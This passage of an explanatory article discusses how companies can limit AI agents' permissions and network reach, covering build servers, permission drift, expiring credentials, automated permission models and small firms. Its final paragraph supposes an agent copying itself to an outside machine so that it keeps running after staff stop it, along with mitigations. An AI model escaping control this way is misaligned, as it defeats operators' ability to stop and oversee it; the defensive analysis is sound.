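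An agent that can reach nothing is safe but can do very little. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would rule out many of the jobs companies want them for. Many companies have already gone beyond that recommendation. In Baron's survey, 44% said their agents worked with cloud infrastructure and 35% with systems for developing and releasing software.

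The build server example shows that a company can sometimes greatly reduce an agent's reach without making it less useful. This is much harder when the job requires broad access. An agent that installs updates on 1,000 laptops can reach 1,000 laptops, however carefully the company manages its credentials. The company could divide the work among ten agents with 100 laptops each, or let the agent prepare updates that a simpler program installs after a person approves them. Both would reduce what an intruder could do with one agent, but dividing the work means managing ten identities, and waiting for approval leaves flaws unpatched for longer.

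A company can compare how much each permission helps an agent do its work with how much it extends the agent's reach. Letting a programming agent read product manuals might save hours a week without giving an intruder access to any new machines. Giving the agent keys on the build server might save only a few minutes per delivery and expose 39 more machines. Most decisions will be less clear, but staff could start by removing permissions that add a lot of reach for little benefit.

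### Permissions grow back

Even a well-designed set of permissions may not last. Suppose a company makes 20 permission changes a week, and each has a 1% chance of accidentally connecting most of the network. After 13 weeks, there is a 93% chance that at least one change has done so. A review every three months would usually come too late, but calculating the agent's reach before each change could catch the problem immediately if the map of the network were accurate.

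Organizations often don't know what their agents can reach. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives by a company that sells login software, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Giving every permission an expiry date would help, because forgotten permissions would lapse even if nobody had recorded them. But some agents would stop working when their permissions ran out, and busy staff might respond by renewing everything automatically.

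Software could handle some of the decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts which data users will let an agent have. Its confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time. At that rate, if forty agents each needed ten such decisions, about 22 of the 400 would be wrong. That may be tolerable for access to someone's calendar but not for administrator rights, where a single mistake could restore the agent's full reach. The model also learns what users prefer, and the accompanying user study found that people still tend to grant too much access.

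### Small organisations and other people's machines

A firm with 15 employees may have nobody who can maintain a map of its network. There is little survey data on such firms, and everyone in Teleport's survey worked for an organisation with at least 500 employees. But a small firm can mostly do without a map if each agent's machine holds a credential for only one service, and that service holds no credentials for anything else. As long as the firm keeps to this rule, an intruder who steals credentials from the machine can use them to reach only that service.

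The firm could run the agent on an isolated machine rented from a cloud provider. The firm would then depend on the provider's barriers, which are probably better than any it could build. However, the rule prevents an agent from combining, for example, email with the firm's accounts, which may be what a small firm wants it to do.

A company can't make an agent's credentials expire, limit its queries or switch it off if the agent is running on someone else's machines. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of NIST's initial project, which focuses on agents that companies can control.

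A company's limits on its agents also restrict outsiders who take over those agents. An intruder who captures one of the 40 programming agents might reach one other machine instead of 40. The limits don't help if the intruder gets in through an employee's laptop and finds an administrator's credential there, so the company has to apply the same rules to people's accounts.

A company's own agent could also copy itself to an outside machine, and the copy would keep running after staff stopped the original. Staff could close the copy's routes back into the company by cancelling any credentials it had taken, but its spread elsewhere would depend on other people's networks. Restricting outgoing connections and access to model weights makes such an escape less likely. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, so a company that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on these measures.
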